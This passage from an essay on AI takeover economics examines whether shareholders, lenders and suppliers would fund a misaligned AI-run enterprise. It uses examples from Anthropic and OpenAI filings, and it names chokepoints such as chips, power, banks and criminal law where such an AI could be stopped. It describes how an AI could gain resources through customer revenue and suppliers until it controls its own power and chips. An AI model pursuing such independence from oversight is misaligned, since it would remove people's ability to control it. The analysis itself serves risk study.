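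Such arrangements have become common. In 2025, 41% of companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over the first three years after listing, while those in technology companies with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that giving up votes makes shareholders richer, because the companies that investors most want to own can demand the most one-sided terms.

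Warnings don't seem to put many investors off either. Investors paid more than the planned price range for Anthropic's shares despite the warnings in its filing. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages covered risks, including the risk that AI systems could take harmful actions at scale without human intervention. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

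Investors might not have taken these warnings very seriously. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger in the filing and tries to sound like a normal company. Yet the filing also says Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to improve its own AI. Investors are therefore already funding a company that plans to give AI more of the work of building AI.

OpenAI warned investors more bluntly, telling them on its website that they could lose all their money and should think of an investment as a donation, according to heise online's *Investments are donations*. It added that money's role might be hard to know once AI had matched human abilities. OpenAI has since raised far more money than most companies ever do. A non-profit foundation controls its board, and an opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that ordinary investors would bear the cost of any conflict between the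 foundation's mission and their profits.

These cases show that many people will invest without control, and even after a company has told them about extreme risks, but not that they would invest without any hope of enforcing their rights. Anthropic's shareholders can sell their shares and go to court, and the non-voting shares carry the same right to profits as the public ones. Its founders are also subject to the same laws as everyone else.

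Loans to governments are closer to the AI case, because lenders often can't force a government to repay. Courts usually can't seize its army or tax offices. But a government that owes $100 billion and needs to borrow another $20 billion next year has a strong reason to pay, since new lenders will check whether it repaid earlier ones. It may also own property abroad that courts can seize, and it usually wants to keep trading with its lenders' countries.

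All these reasons depend on the borrower still needing other people. They would protect the backers of an AI that had won a market but still bought its electricity and borrowed from banks, though they would do little if the AI had taken control of the power stations and the banks.

### Suppliers don't need to trust the winner

A cloud provider that is paid in advance doesn't need to expect the AI to succeed. If it charges $100 for computing power that costs $80 to supply, it makes $20 whether the AI later wins, fails or breaks its promises to shareholders. The test p × h × M > 1 + r doesn't apply to the provider, because its profit doesn't depend on a later payoff.

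Suppliers could therefore keep serving an AI long after informed investors had stopped funding it. The AI could get the money it needs from customers, who too receive their side of the exchange immediately. An AI that sells useful services could buy computing power, use it to improve those services and sell more of them. This is closer to Critch's production web than to a crowd of investors backing a winner, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that the AI will be generous after it wins.

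A supplier takes on more risk if it has to wait for its money. If it sends its bill after 60 days, it could lose two months of sales. If it spends $10 billion on a data centre for the AI and receives $2.5 billion a year after running costs, it needs four years to recover its money. Like a lender, it has to judge whether the AI will still be paying in year four. It would lose less from a default if it could rent the data centre to someone else.

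A supplier can also be a shareholder. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November 2026. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, which halved the $20 billion of further financing Anthropic could request from it. If either company were dealing with an AI-run enterprise, it could lose money on its shares and loans even if the enterprise had paid every equipment bill on time.

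Suppliers also have more power than shareholders who have already invested. An AI that needs new chips and electricity every month has to keep its suppliers satisfied, just as Myerson's ruler has to keep the captains willing to fight. It no longer has to satisfy them once it can make its own chips and run its own power stations.

### What could stop the money

An AI-run enterprise would usually need a bank account, and a bank or court could freeze it. Cryptocurrency would only partly avoid this problem. The AI could hold the money itself, but most companies that build data centres want income they can spend in the ordinary economy, and the exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into dollars can refuse the AI's funds.

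A small automated business could be much harder to stop. Alexander imagines a ride-hailing app that accepts bitcoin and offers a share of its income to anyone who provides the computing power to run it. The government could arrest the programmer, but to shut down the business it would have to arrest every driver and passenger. The app can run on scattered computers because it needs very little computing power, whereas an AI competing to be the most capable in the world needs a great deal.

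Criminal law could deter backers who know what they are funding, since many legal systems punish people who knowingly pay for a crime. Suppose a backer faced a 20% chance of a penalty worth five times their investment. The expected penalty would equal the whole investment and reduce the average return in the first example from $1.25 to 25 cents. But the threat does little to deter people who think the business is harmless, and prosecutors may struggle to prove what a backer knew.

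Chips and power are easier to control than money. Few companies make the most advanced chips, and a large data centre can use as much electricity as a nuclear reactor produces. Nobody can move a data centre that size overnight or easily hide it. An AI with a billion dollars in a secret account would still have to persuade someone to sell it chips, connect them to the grid and keep the building running.

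This weakens the third step of the argument. Small shareholders may be unable to change the outcome, but a chipmaker, a major cloud provider or a government might be able to. In the earlier example of a project that needs seven of ten contributions, an investor who controls four of them can stop the project by refusing to contribute.

Suppose a cloud provider could make $10 billion by serving a misaligned AI. Its owners think an AI victory would be as bad for them as losing $1 trillion. If refusing reduces the AI's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, they avoid an expected loss of $200 billion and should refuse. But if a competitor would take the contract, refusing might reduce the AI's chance by only one percentage point. They would then avoid an expected loss of just $10 billion, the same as the profit they gave up.

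Large suppliers can therefore face the same problem as small investors, but a few companies can agree on a common policy more easily than 100,000 shareholders can. A government can also forbid all the suppliers in its territory to serve the AI, so that none of them loses the contract to a domestic competitor.

Governments may compete with each other too. In one version of Critch's story, countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and grow richer, and stricter countries either relax their rules or fall behind. Later, governments can't shut down the companies without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. Refusing to supply a misaligned AI is therefore most likely to work early, while the AI still needs chips from a few sellers and before millions of people rely on what it provides.
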